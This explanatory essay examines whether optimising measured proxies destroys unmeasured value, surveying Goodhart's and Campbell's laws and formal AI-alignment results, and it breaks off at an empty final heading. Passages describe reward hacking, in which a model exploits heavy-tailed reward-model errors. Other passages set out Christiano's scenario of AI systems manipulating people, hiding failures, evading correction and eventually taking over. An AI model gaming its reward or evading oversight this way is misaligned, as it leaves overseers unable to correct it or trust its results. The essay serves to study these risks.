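# Does optimising what is measured destroy value that is not? The claim, its critics and the evidence

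## What the claim says

People often pursue a number in place of the thing they want. A school system that wants educated children tracks test scores, and a government that wants its citizens to live well tracks gross domestic product. AI developers do something similar when they train a model to maximise a score. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, a philosophical study of when this goes wrong, Neth calls such a number a proxy, which is now the standard term. People have long worried that the harder they work to improve a proxy, the more they lose of whatever it leaves out, and that they fail to see the loss because the number keeps improving.

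If a local authority judges a primary school on reading and mathematics scores, the head might raise them by moving two afternoons a week from history and music to practice papers. The education historian Diane Ravitch regards this as a predictable result of high-stakes testing. In *What Is Campbell's Law* (2012), she lists a narrowed curriculum among its effects, along with cheating and teaching to the test.

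Someone who complains about this school could mean any of three things:

- Unmeasured value has fallen. The pupils know less history and play less music than they did, and the authority's scores do not register either.
- Total value has fallen. Counting everything that parents, pupils and teachers care about, measured or not, the gain in reading and mathematics does not make up for what went.
- Nobody has noticed, because the authority looks at the scores and the scores are up.

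Any of the three claims can be true while another is false, though people tend to assert them together. If the pupils could barely read before, the extra afternoons may be worth more than the music they replaced, so that unmeasured value falls but total value rises. A testing scheme can also backfire. If drill bores the pupils, they may read worse and score worse while music carries on as before, so that total value falls with no change in the unmeasured part. Parents may complain about the missing music within a week, or it may fade unnoticed in a school that is better overall.

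### Worse than before, or worse than possible

Neth distinguishes two kinds of loss. Actual loss is how much worse things are after people have maximised the proxy than they were before. Ideal loss is how much worse things are than the best outcome people could have reached with the same resources. There can be an ideal loss without an actual loss, if maximising the proxy improves things by less than was possible.

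Neth's toy example has two goods, happiness and beauty, which draw on one limited stock of resources. Total value is the sum of the two, but the optimiser measures only happiness. Maximising happiness yields about 4.25 units of it and no beauty. From a starting point of 3 units of each good, total value falls from 6 to about 4.25, which is an actual loss. From 2 units of each, it rises from 4 to about 4.25, because that starting point is well below capacity. Many real schools may be in that position. The best attainable mix is about 3.32 units of each, or roughly 6.6 in total, so the ideal loss is about 2.4 from either starting point.

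Ideal loss is easy to show, because almost any simplified target falls short of the best conceivable use of the same effort. A defender of school testing can admit this without weakening the case for testing. To say that optimisation *destroys* value is to assert an actual loss. Ideal loss matters for a different decision, whether to put resources into something better than the proxy. In Neth's model, finding and pursuing the true goal is worthwhile as long as the value given up to do so is no greater than the ideal loss.

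Actual loss is still hard to observe, because schools and hospitals change for many reasons besides their targets. If a school cuts music lessons after introducing the tests, the cause might be a budget cut in the same year. Comparing places that adopted a measure with similar places that did not is usually more informative than comparing the same place before and after.

### Unmeasured is not unmeasurable

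When an authority tests only reading and mathematics, a researcher can still use other measures. The researcher could set the pupils a history test on which nothing depends, count the hours of music on the timetable, or give an unfamiliar reading test to see whether the gain in reading is real. These are called held-out measures, meaning that they earn the school no reward. Such measures make the claim testable, because no study could support or contradict a claim about value that nobody could ever measure.

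A good deal of value lies between these extremes. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) lists aims of education that include life satisfaction, fitness for the future job market, intellectual curiosity and informed citizenship. These are hard to measure because they take decades to show and often conflict with one another, though researchers could follow pupils into middle age and ask them. There is presumably also some value that no survey can measure, and held-out measures provide evidence about it only by analogy. If history and music do not suffer under a testing regime, that is some reason to think that subtler things have not suffered either, but a weak one, because the values that are easiest to check may also be the easiest to protect.

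### Four kinds of distortion

Stories about bad targets usually treat several processes as one. Many of the stock examples come from a 1976 paper by Donald T. Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on evaluating social programmes, and his cases help to distinguish the processes.

Falsifying a measure at first changes only the number. When some American police departments came under pressure over their clearance rate, the proportion of crimes they solve, officers left complaints unrecorded until they had solved them. This did not make the streets more dangerous, but harm comes later, when people make decisions based on the false figure.

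People can shift their effort towards what is measured without falsifying any records, so an auditor who checks the records will find nothing wrong. Campbell described a government employment office where rating staff by the number of cases they handled produced quick, useless interviews. Rating them by the number of people they placed led them to concentrate on the easiest applicants and neglect those who most needed help. In his account of Soviet industry, a nail factory makes the largest nails when its target is set by weight and the smallest when it is set by number.

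A measure can also change what people care about. A head teacher who has cut music to drill for tests will bring it back once the pressure lifts if they still care about it, but not if they have come to think that scores *are* education. Manheim describes managers who forget that their measures are imperfect and treat them as identical to the goal, which management researchers call surrogation. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen uses a related term, value capture, for adopting a simplified measure as one's own goal. Campbell thought that something like this had happened in Vietnam, where the American military introduced the body count as a cautious, checkable figure for enemy losses, and having bodies to count became a military goal in itself.

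Optimising a measure can harm outsiders even when nothing is wrong with the measure. Suppose a factory makes exactly what its customers ordered while polluting a river. Economists call the party who wants something done the principal and the party who does it the agent. Here both are satisfied, but the people downstream are harmed. A more accurate measure of what the customers want would not help, because the customers do not care about the river.

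Real cases mix these processes. Campbell, drawing on Jerome Skolnick's study of American policing, reported that a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, including, Skolnick believed, some he had not committed. The deal falsified the clearance rate and benefited both the police and the burglar, while victims whose burglars were still at large had no say in it. The distinctions still matter for evidence, because proof that teachers altered answer sheets does not show that history lessons suffered, and a school where nobody cheats may still have given up teaching history.

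### Campbell, Goodhart, Kerr and Strathern

Writers who worry about proxies usually cite one of four authors, often as if all four had made the same point.

Campbell's law, from the 1976 paper, predicts that the more weight officials put on a quantitative indicator when making decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt the number. It also predicts that the indicator will be more apt to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor", in the wording Ravitch quotes. This second prediction is close to the claim that unmeasured value falls. Campbell took it seriously but admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal. He also thought that achievement tests could be valuable indicators when teachers aim at general competence, and that problems start when the scores become the goal.

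Opponents of school testing often cite Campbell. A commentary from the Fordham Institute, an American education think tank, argues that they overlook his constructive side, and that he considered measurement essential and thought concrete steps could reduce distortion. Both sides have a point, since Campbell called his own laws pessimistic but then recommended outside evaluators and research into indicators that seemed to resist corruption.

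In 1970 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, and Andrew Crockett found a fairly stable relationship between the money supply and movements in output and prices, as *Changing Fortunes of Central Banking* (2018) recounts. Central banks in several countries then began to use such relationships to try to control inflation. Each tended to target the monetary aggregate (a defined total of money in the economy) that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of the relationships had broken down. Goodhart later wrote in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that, remarkably, the breakdown seemed most extreme for the aggregates the banks had chosen. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, he observed that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

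He meant the line as a joke, and by his own account it rested on limited observation and no deeper analysis. In an interview quoted in Radix UK's *Big data*, he says he is better known for it than for perhaps hundreds of more serious articles. Some later evidence fits it. *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, a 1986 Reserve Bank of Australia paper, reports that an economist named Andersen compared developed economies and found that in each country the targeted aggregate related to the wider economy differently from the untargeted ones. This doesn't show that the relationship collapsed, but it suggests that the targeting itself made a difference.

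Goodhart's remark is about prediction. When the link between money and inflation breaks, the central bank can no longer use one to predict the other. Whether anything valuable got worse is a separate question. He explains the break mostly through behaviour. People adjust to the new target, and the authorities, who want to show success, may change their own conduct or overlook manipulation. Manheim similarly says that Campbell looks at how metrics distort behaviour, while Goodhart looks at how inference breaks down when the rules change. Manheim adds that a correlation can weaken without any misbehaviour. Height correlates with skill at basketball, but among the very tallest people, the best players are unlikely to be the tallest. The more strictly a coach selects for height, the less reliably it predicts skill, even though nobody has cheated or become a worse player.

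Steven Kerr's essay on rewards also dates from 1975. The updated version, *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (1995), starts from the observation that most organisms find out what earns a reward and then do it, or pretend to, often doing almost nothing else. An organisation that rewards A while hoping for B should therefore expect A. Even if A is measured perfectly, whoever set the reward is at fault for rewarding the wrong behaviour. Kerr's remedy is to reward the behaviour that the organisation wants.

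Two papers have criticised that remedy on different grounds. *On the folly of hoping for A* (2008) objects that later accounting research narrowed Kerr's "reward system" to incentive pay, as though measuring and paying were enough to produce the desired behaviour. *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B* (1994) had already objected to the idea that good conduct is entirely the organisation's responsibility, arguing that this asks the impossible of organisations and demeans the people in them.

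The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the sentence that most people now know as Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", in a 1997 article on audit in British universities. She credited the idea to Keith Hoskin, who had published a similar version a year earlier. Her wording extends Goodhart's remark from monetary statistics to measures of every kind, but it still concerns only how good the measure is. For example, she wrote that the more people expect good examination results, the worse the results become at telling one student from another. Elsewhere in the article she made a separate claim about value, arguing that audit endangers the university life it inspects.

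So Goodhart's law, in either wording, is poor support for the claim that optimising a measure destroys value, because a measure can stop being informative while what it measures improves. For example, if every child in a district learns to read well, their reading scores will bunch at the top and no longer rank them.

### Where people disagree

One view is that loss is the default, because anyone who pushes a partial measure far enough will take resources from whatever it leaves out. Many economists think loss depends on how incentives are designed. They argue that rewarding one task mainly threatens another when the two compete for the same effort, and that an employer can weaken the reward or spread it more widely. Nguyen and others argue that the damage is to people's values, which narrow to fit the metric. Defenders of measurement think the danger is overstated. They argue that metrics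 have brought improvements in medicine, public safety and schooling, as even Manheim grants, and that people can spot a bad target and fix it.

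## The formal argument from incomplete objectives

The most precise defence of the view that loss is the default comes from people who study AI. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, summarised it in an online discussion that Neth quotes. He warned that when a system optimises a function of many variables but its objective depends on only some of them, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", which is bad if people care about one of those variables. He compared this to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

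The extreme values are a side effect. If a courier firm plans its routes only for the shortest delivery time, the plan will have the vans going as fast as they can, because going faster always saves time and nothing in the objective counts against it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, argued more boldly in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that if the designers of an AI got every human value right except one, the future it built could still be dull and pointless. His *In Praise of Boredom* argues that losing any one of sympathy, boredom or consciousness would forfeit most of the future's expected value. A civilisation without boredom, for example, might find one good experience and repeat it forever.

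This claim about total value is much stronger than the claim that unmeasured value falls, because it requires that no amount of the other goods can make up for the missing one. In the comments under *Value is Fragile*, the economist Robin Hanson wrote that he had read all of Yudkowsky's posts and still disagreed. He asked whether, if Yudkowsky was right, the universe had been terribly lucky to produce human-like values at all. Yudkowsky replied that it looks lucky only because people judge the result by the values it gave them. Another commenter agreed that relentless optimisation of a slightly wrong goal would make for a dull universe, but thought that only an agent with an overwhelming advantage over all its rivals could optimise that relentlessly. A third complained that the thesis had no definite meaning until someone specified the range of possible goals and how to sample from it.

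### A model with a shared budget

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) expresses part of this intuition as a mathematical model. The model represents the state of the world as a list of attributes that people care about. True value rises with every attribute, and so does cost. A state is feasible only if its total cost is within a fixed budget. Each attribute also has a minimum level.

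People can't write down everything they value, so they give the agent a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes and increases with each of them. The agent then changes the world step by step, staying within the budget, until the proxy is as high as possible. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume almost nothing about which steps it takes.

They illustrate the model with a platform that recommends content. True value is the sum of four attributes its designers care about: advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. The squares of the four attributes can total at most 100, which represents users' limited attention. The designers leave diversity and well-being out of the proxy because they are hard to measure. In the simulation, true value rises at first, levels off and then falls quickly. It ends below its starting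 level whichever two attributes the proxy includes.

This result depends heavily on the starting point. If no attribute can fall below zero, the agent ends with about 7.07 units each of revenue and engagement quality and none of the rest, for a total of 14.1. Five units of every attribute would total 20. A platform therefore loses value if its starting total is above 14.1 and gains value if it is below. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that their platform starts with a chronological or random ranking that is already good for diversity and well-being.

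### Why omitted attributes end at their floor

They prove in Theorem 1 that if the process settles at all, it settles at a state where every omitted attribute is at its minimum. In a school whose proxy counts reading but not music, for example, the process could settle only once music had fallen to its minimum.

1. Suppose the school has reached the highest possible score and music is still above its floor.
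2. Cut music slightly, without going below the floor. Music uses resources, so the cut frees some.
3. The score does not depend on music, so it stays the same.
4. Spend the freed resources on reading. Because costs change smoothly, some increase in reading is always small enough to afford.
5. The score is now higher than the highest possible score, which is a contradiction. Music must have been at its floor already.

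The proof does not depend on true value, so the school would make the same cuts even if music were the most important thing it taught. For the same reason, the theorem alone cannot establish that anything has gone wrong. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that the best available state might even be one in which every omitted attribute is at its minimum.

The argument depends most on step 2, which assumes that every attribute always competes with the others for resources. If music lessons helped children to read, cutting them might free some hours but still lower the reading score, and the argument would fail. The proof also assumes an agent that finds and makes every trade that raises its score, however small, unlike a head teacher who makes two or three changes to the timetable and then gets on with other work.

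Neth notes that the proof applies both to proxies that measure part of what people value and to proxies that have only correlated with it in the past. As long as the proxy and what people value draw on the same budget, the agent will push what people value to its minimum. This is one explanation of why a correlation might break once someone tries to use it for control, as Goodhart observed of the money supply.

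### Happiness and beauty, worked through

The budget in Neth's example of happiness and beauty shows how total value changes as the agent drives beauty to its floor. With x for happiness, which the agent maximises, and y for beauty, neither of which can fall below zero, it is

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20.

The exponents make each further unit of a good use twice as much of the budget as the one before. The best mix splits the budget evenly, so 2^x = 2^y = 10, which gives about 3.32 units of each good. The agent ends with 4.25 units of happiness, where 2^x = 19, because zero beauty still uses 2^0 = 1 of the budget.

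Suppose that the agent spends any spare resources first and only then starts to cut beauty. The budget fixes how much happiness it can afford at each stage:

| Beauty remaining | Happiness affordable | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.58 | 6.58 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 1 | 4.17 | 5.17 |
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |

If each good starts at 3 units, total value first rises to 6.58, then returns to its starting level once the agent has removed one unit of beauty. If each starts at 2 units, there is enough slack for happiness to double and total value to reach 6 before beauty falls.

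Most of the damage comes late and brings very little gain. Giving up the last unit of beauty adds less than 0.08 of a unit of happiness. An observer who watched only the proxy would see it rise throughout, but more and more slowly.

### How bad it can get

In this example, the floor at zero limits the damage. If the floor is −1, so that the world can be actively ugly, the total ends at about 3.3, which is below the total at either starting point. With a floor of −10, the total is about −5.7, although happiness barely changes, at 4.32.

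Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 2 generalises this. It covers any incomplete proxy, any attribute the proxy omits and any level of true value, however terrible. Under a condition called compactness, there is a floor on that attribute low enough that full optimisation brings true value down to that level or below, whatever method the agent uses.

Compactness is a condition on both what people value and what the budget allows. For every level of value u, and ignoring the floors, the states that fit within the budget and are worth at least u must form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, moving far enough in any direction must lead to a state that exceeds the budget or is worth less than u.

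The proof reuses the trade from Theorem 1. A state is acceptable if it is feasible and worth at least u. If any acceptable states exist, compactness guarantees that one of them has the highest proxy score. From that state, an agent can cut an omitted attribute slightly and use the freed resources to increase a measured one, provided the floor is low enough to permit the cut. The new state is feasible and scores higher than every acceptable state. An agent that maximises the proxy will therefore end up in an unacceptable state.

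Ordinary diminishing returns can be enough to satisfy the compactness condition. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the extra value gained per extra unit of resources used to increase it. Given some technical assumptions, compactness holds if each attribute's sensitivity shrinks towards zero as the attribute increases. An agent that keeps increasing the same few attributes then gains less and less value for what it gives up.

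The first of Neth's two objections is that the theorem shows optimisation would be disastrous if the floors were low enough, but they may not be. A school can't teach fewer than zero hours of music, and the law may require it to teach some. If a rule in the worked example kept beauty from falling below 2, the agent would stop at a total of 6, which is no loss from the better start and a large gain from the worse one. However, someone would have to measure beauty well enough to enforce the rule.

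Neth's other objection is that compactness rules out any value function with a limit to how bad things can get. If no state is worth less than zero, the set of states worth at least zero includes every feasible state. Without the floors, that set is unbounded and so not compact. Yet maximising happiness alone is just as misguided when value has a lower limit. Neth shows this by rescaling total value in his example to lie between 0 and 1, keeping the order of the states the same. Compactness fails on the new scale, but the agent still ends up in the same corner, which is still worse than an even split. Compactness can't be what explains the loss, because a change of scale can remove it while the loss remains.

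### Neth's two conditions

Neth replaces compactness with two simpler conditions. Minimal Balance holds if, in every feasible state where true value is highest, at least one omitted attribute is above its floor. Maximising the proxy must then miss the best outcome, because by Theorem 1 it puts all the omitted attributes at their floors. Actual Balance holds if some omitted attribute is currently above its floor and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the present one. If so, maximising the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than they were at the start.

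The two conditions match the two kinds of loss. Write u for true value, s₀ for the starting state and s* for the state that maximises the proxy, assuming there is only one. Then

ideal loss = (highest feasible u) − u(s*)

actual loss = u(s₀) − u(s*)

Minimal Balance makes the ideal loss positive, and Actual Balance does the same for the actual loss. In the worked example, both conditions hold from (3, 3), but only Minimal Balance holds from (2, 2).

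Even Minimal Balance can fail. Suppose that x and y cost the same, the budget allows 5 units, and true value is x + 2y. People who target only y lose nothing, because the best use of the budget is to spend it all on y. Neth thinks such cases are unusual. He defends Minimal Balance by imagining the attributes as parties bargaining over a fixed sum, where a reasonable settlement would not leave every unrepresented party with nothing.

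He defends Actual Balance by arguing that the world is already somewhat well rounded and that there is usually some reason for the way things are. That is a reasonable presumption about a functioning school, but nearly the whole argument depends on it, because given Theorem 1, Actual Balance comes close to assuming that the end point is worse than the start. Two people can accept every theorem here and still disagree about a particular school, because one thinks it resembles (3, 3) and the other (2, 2). Only evidence about that school and its pupils can settle their disagreement.

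All these results concern where the process ends, and none gives its speed. Neth accepts this limit and grants that the model also leaves out uncertainty, strategic behaviour and changes with other causes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a small increase in the proxy also raises true value if the proxy covers the attributes with the highest sensitivity at the starting point and the agent doesn't waste resources. Proposals to update the proxy regularly, or to stop early, are meant to keep the process within the range where this holds. The formal argument therefore supports a claim about extreme optimisation pressure. How much pressure counts as extreme depends on the shape of the costs, which nobody knows outside toy examples.

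### When the error is only noise

A different argument treats the proxy as true value plus an error. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways the relationship between a proxy and a goal can break down under optimisation.

They call the mildest one regressional. Anyone who selects for a high score also selects for errors that happen to raise it, like a basketball coach who picks only the tallest players. In the extremal variant, selection reaches extreme values at which the old relationship no longer holds. A wind gauge may read too low in winds faster than it was designed for, so its highest readings understate the damage to expect. In the causal variant, someone's own intervention changes the relationship. A planner who puts up windmills wherever the wind is strong may build so many that they slow it down. The adversarial variant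 involves other agents with their own goals. The usual example is the story, possibly a legend, that British officials in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect it, and there ended up being more snakes than before.

In all four cases, the proxy loses its value as information, but that doesn't necessarily make anything else worse. The same is true of the loss Goodhart described in his own remark. The cobra bounty, if it happened, did leave people worse off.

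Manheim and Garrabrant regard regressional error as unavoidable with any imperfect measure. Suppose that an option's score is the sum of its true value and an error, and that the two are independent and each follow a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If someone picks an option with a score of 4, value and error each contribute half of the score on average, so the expected true value is 2. That is less than the score, but more than the average of 0 for an option picked at random. The gain shrinks as the measure gets noisier. If the error has four times the variance of the value, the expected value at a score of 4 is only 0.8.

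Independent error can't turn that gain into a loss when people accept every option that scores above a cut-off. Good and bad options have errors drawn from the same distribution, but a good option can pass with a less favourable error, so it is at least as likely to pass as a bad one. The options that pass are therefore, on average, at least as good as the whole pool.

The guarantee does not hold without independence. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes a choice between ten actions. Five are worth $10 each, and the estimates of their value are usually within a couple of dollars. The other five would each lose $20, but their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. Someone who picks the action with the highest estimate has about a nine in ten chance of choosing a bad one, since at least one of the five less reliable estimates is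 likely to be far too high. Choosing at random would be much better, because the worst options here also have the largest errors.

### Heavy tails

Even when error is independent of value, its distribution matters. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies heavy-tailed errors, whose extreme values become rarer more slowly than any exponential curve. When heavy-tailed quantities add up to a very large total, the most likely reason is that one of them is enormous. If the error has a much heavier tail than the value, an extremely high score almost certainly comes from an extreme error and is almost no guide to value.

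An invented example illustrates the problem, although it only crudely represents a heavy tail. An employer scores job applicants, whose true quality follows a standard normal distribution. The scores are accurate except that one applicant in a thousand, no better or worse than the others, has invented a qualification that adds 100 points. If the employer hires everyone who scores above 2, the average recruit has a true quality of about 2.3. Raising the cutoff to 3 lowers the average to 1.9. With a cutoff of 4, almost everyone who passes has invented the qualification, and the average is 0.1, only slightly better than hiring at random.

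Kwa and colleagues prove a general version. If value and error are independent and the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the value's, then as the cut-off rises without limit, the expected value of whatever passes falls back to the average of the whole pool, but not below it. If the error's tail is sufficiently light and value has no upper limit, expected value rises without limit instead.

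Kwa and colleagues are mainly interested in reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model to produce answers that score highly with a reward model, itself trained to predict human ratings. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model's behaviour. Kwa and colleagues show that this penalty may not help when errors give the reward a heavy tail. A model can get an arbitrarily high average reward, with almost no drift and no gain in usefulness over the original, by very occasionally giving an answer that the reward model wildly overrates.

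They then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and 16,000 chatbot-written texts with the larger one. The rewards mostly followed something close to a bell curve, although the larger model's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. A deliberate search for overrated text found none with a remarkable reward. These results are decent evidence that catastrophic errors of this kind were not a problem for those two models, but both are small by current standards, and Kwa and colleagues expect that future sources of reward could behave differently.

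They also doubt that value and error are independent in practice. They suggest that value could decline because of trade-offs between value and error, and cite Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's shared budget as an example. In Neth's version, once the agent has used the whole budget, raising happiness above 3.32 loses more value through reduced beauty than it adds. Above that level, a higher score means a worse state, which independent noise could never cause for someone who accepts everything above a cut-off.

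So it matters whether people use a proxy to choose among things that already exist or to decide what to produce. A university that admits students by test score will find some of them disappointing, though they should still be better on average than students picked at random. A school that rearranges its timetable to raise its scores can leave its pupils worse off than before. The distinction blurs once applicants hear about the test and give up other things to prepare for it.

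### Almost the right values

In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) argue that a designer cannot escape this problem just by leaving nothing out of the objective. They imagine researchers who can guarantee that an agent's values are close to human values, but not identical. The researchers then release the agent, whose power to optimise grows without limit. Cross and colleagues call the agent's values catastrophic if, in that limit, every way of optimising them reduces expected human value to the lowest level possible in that world.

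The simplest case is a world with a finite number of states, N, in which humans and the agent each rate every state from 0 to 1. The researchers can guarantee that the two disagree on at most a fraction β of the states. If humans don't rate all the states equally and rate none of them 1, catastrophic values can pass the researchers' test whenever β is at least 1/N, which allows at least one disagreement. The proof constructs an agent whose ratings match the human ratings on every state except the worst, which it rates 1. The agent therefore prefers the worst state to all others.

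Cross and colleagues give the example of an agent that controls two railway switches as two trains approach. People rate the outcome 0.9 if both trains go straight on, 0.7 or 0.4 if one of them turns, and 0 if both turn, because they will crash. An agent that agrees with the first three ratings but rates the crash 1 will aim for the crash. The number of outcomes doubles with every extra switch, so with 20 switches an agent could agree with people about all but one of more than a million outcomes and still aim for that one.

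People are a little safer if they consider some states perfect, because an agent with catastrophic values must then misjudge every one of those states as well as the worst one. As long as people use at least three different ratings, the threshold for β rises to (number of perfect states + 1)/N, so people are safer the more outcomes they would be happy with. In a continuous world, no threshold is safe. However small the tolerated error, an agent's values can match human values almost everywhere and still have a thin spike at the worst point.

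Cross and colleagues also use Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's attributes, but include all of them in the agent's objective. Like people, the agent prefers more of each attribute, and it differs from them only in how it trades one off against another. It will at least reach a state where no attribute can increase without another falling, but some agent of this kind will choose whichever such state people like least. A restaurant's AI manager might care about both the number of meals served and customers' satisfaction, and still sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

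In Neth's example, an agent that maximises a weighted sum of happiness and beauty will abandon beauty entirely only if it gives beauty less than one nineteenth of its proper weight. If it gives beauty half its proper weight, it still reaches a total of about 6.47, compared with the best possible 6.64. In a world like this, value is not fragile to moderate errors in the weights. Leaving beauty out does far more damage because it amounts to giving beauty a weight of zero.

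The theorems in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* prove that harmful proxies exist among those that pass a given test, but Cross and colleagues stress that they haven't shown such proxies to be likely. This is the main reason not to read the theorems as forecasts. They admit that the spike at the worst point is not a very natural thing for an agent to value, and they expect that under a strict test the most natural proxies would serve people well. They still take the results as a reason to build systems that optimise less hard, such as quantilizers, which pick from among the better options instead of always picking the best.

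To estimate how likely a catastrophe is, someone would have to say how likely training is to produce each possible set of values. The commenter's 2009 question about how to sample from the possible goals raised this problem, and it is still unanswered. Cross and colleagues consider assuming that simpler values are more probable, since there is some evidence that machine learning favours simple solutions. But they point out that simplicity depends on the language used to describe the values, and that a suitable choice of language can make the probability of a given set of values as high or as low as one likes.

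## The argument from AI-driven optimisation of society

The formal results concern a single agent that pushes one objective to its limit. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that many ordinary AI systems, each good at raising one number, might also cause a society to lose what it values. The post describes what might happen if nobody solves alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to try to do what people want. Part I, "You get what you measure", is about proxies, and Part II is about AI systems that seek power.

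In the comments under the post, Christiano wrote that his median outcome was one in which people solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

### From trial and error to a society nobody steers

A campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try different messages and keep whichever works best. Trial and error is much less useful for helping Bob work out whether he *should* vote for Alice, because it may take decades to find out whether she helped create the society he wants. To help him decide, the campaigner has to understand the issues well enough to know why a piece of advice is good.

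Christiano gives several pairs of goals that differ in this way:

| Easier to measure | Harder to measure |
|---|---|
| Persuading someone | Helping them to find out what is true |
| Making someone feel less uncertain | Adding to what they know |
| Raising reported life satisfaction | Helping people to live good lives |
| Reducing reported crime | Preventing crime |
| Increasing wealth on paper | Increasing real control over resources |

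The two goals in each pair usually go together. A police force that prevents burglaries will receive fewer reports of burglary. But it will also receive fewer if burglaries become difficult to report, and the more thoroughly anyone searches for ways to reduce reports, the more likely they are to find this method.

From there the argument has five steps:

1. People already find it easier to pursue goals that they can measure within a short time.
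2. Machine learning widens the gap, because it lets people test huge numbers of strategies and keep the ones that score best.
3. Firms, police forces and legislatures hand more of their decisions to systems that pursue proxies, and the proxies gradually come apart from their purposes.
4. For a while, people notice the failures and repair them by improving the proxies or banning the worst abuses.
5. Eventually society becomes too complex for people to repair by thinking about it. They need trial and error to find the repairs too, so they judge the repairs by something measurable.

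The first step is an empirical claim about the present, although Christiano offers no data for it. The second is partly empirical, since researchers can check whether AI has so far improved measured performance more than unmeasured quality, and partly a forecast, because it assumes that developers will keep building AI in much the same way. Tobias Baumann questioned this in the comments. He pointed out that human organisations also chase what is easy to measure, and that difficulty with vaguer goals might be a limitation of current methods that more general AI would overcome. Christiano agreed that this difficulty was not a necessary feature of AI, and said he was describing what he thought was most likely to go wrong.

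The other three steps are forecasts. In the third, Christiano expects companies that maximise profit to end up mostly manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extorting and stealing. Police forces would create a false sense of security and suppress complaints. Legislators would pass laws that seem to address real problems while the public becomes less able to see what the problems are. Investors who try to do some good with their profits would be surrounded by advisers who manipulate them into thinking they have.

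Donald Hobson, another commenter, was less worried because he expected people to catch most of the tricks. An AI rewarded for low crime figures might make the crime report form longer, but people would soon realise what it was doing. They would have to patch the system many times before it found a method that nobody noticed. Christiano's fourth step allows for this. Researchers can test whether repairs keep up with failures in existing institutions, but the fifth step concerns a society much harder to understand than any that exists.

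The argument depends mostly on that fifth step. For example, a government might suspect its police AI of hiding crimes and want another AI to audit it. If officials can't follow the reasoning of the candidate auditors, they might choose the auditor that reports the most irregularities, or the one that does most to restore public confidence in the figures. Either way, they would be relying on another proxy. Christiano adds that the combined effect of millions of systems pursuing simple goals would eventually work against large-scale reforms.

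He does not expect a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. For a while, people really will be getting richer. The early signs will look like familiar problems, such as corporate lobbying, and intellectuals will have reasonable arguments about whether the AI systems' aims are any worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. Many ordinary people will vaguely sense that something is wrong, but their demands for reform will mostly be badly directed. The systems are working to improve the same statistics that might settle the argument.

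Christiano predicts that a country that decided to slow down would quickly fall behind economically and militarily. Its citizens would also be comparing themselves with neighbours whose AI systems were optimising for the appearance of prosperity. This forecast is as much about rivalry between states as about AI, and it would fail if the main powers agreed to slow down together.

### What people would lose

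Readers disagree about what is lost in this story. In a comment on Sam Clarke's *Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (2020), the AI alignment researcher Rohin Shah summarised it this way: as AI systems take over more of the economy, human values become less influential relative to the proxies, and humanity loses control over the future. Part I of Christiano's post ends the same way, with current human values as "just one of many forces in the world". On this reading, humanity loses part of its share of influence, which can happen while people grow healthier and richer.

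Christiano illustrated this in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan by imagining someone who is extremely rich on paper but whose instructions to subordinates never seem to produce results. This person never works out whom to talk to or hold accountable, though they may still live very comfortably.

Others think the story describes daily life getting worse while the statistics look excellent. The post partly supports this reading, since extortion and suppressed complaints would make most people's lives worse. Zvi Mowshowitz commented that much of this was already happening and that machine learning had made it much worse. He thought civilisation had little ability left to get anything that people couldn't measure quickly.

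The two readings need different evidence. If daily life is getting worse, as the second reading claims, held-out measures should show it. For example, researchers could ask a random sample of people whether they have been victims of crime and compare the answers with police figures. A good result would be evidence against the second reading but not the first, because people can be safe and content in a society they no longer control. To test the first reading, researchers would have to find out whether human decisions still make a difference, perhaps by checking whether a government can withdraw an AI system from its courts or army when it wants to. Studies of schools and hospitals bear mostly on the second reading.

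The comfortable period might not last long. Carl Shulman, who also writes about AI risk, complained in the comments that Christiano's wording hid the end state, in which AI systems control the military and humanity can't fight back. Christiano agreed there had been a miscommunication and that, if things went wrong, a robot takeover might follow in about a year. He had focused on the earlier period because it was the last chance to prevent the outcome. Shulman thought the intermediate state was unstable. People with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to improve alignment further and reverse things like manipulative news feeds, but if they had already lost the power to reverse them, they would lose nearly everything.

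The amount of value at stake is very uncertain. Clarke lists four possible outcomes, ranging from slow extinction to a world much better than today's that is a loss only compared with the most humanity could have achieved. A comment under *Sam Clarke's Shortform* suggests that Part I would be less bad than Part II, because systems that pursue poor proxies for human aims might at least leave people alone. Christiano told Filan that the risk of failing to align AI made the future perhaps 10% or 20% worse in expectation, and guessed that a complete failure would make it close to 100% worse. These are personal estimates, and they cover Part II as well as Part I.

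### Why a society might not turn back

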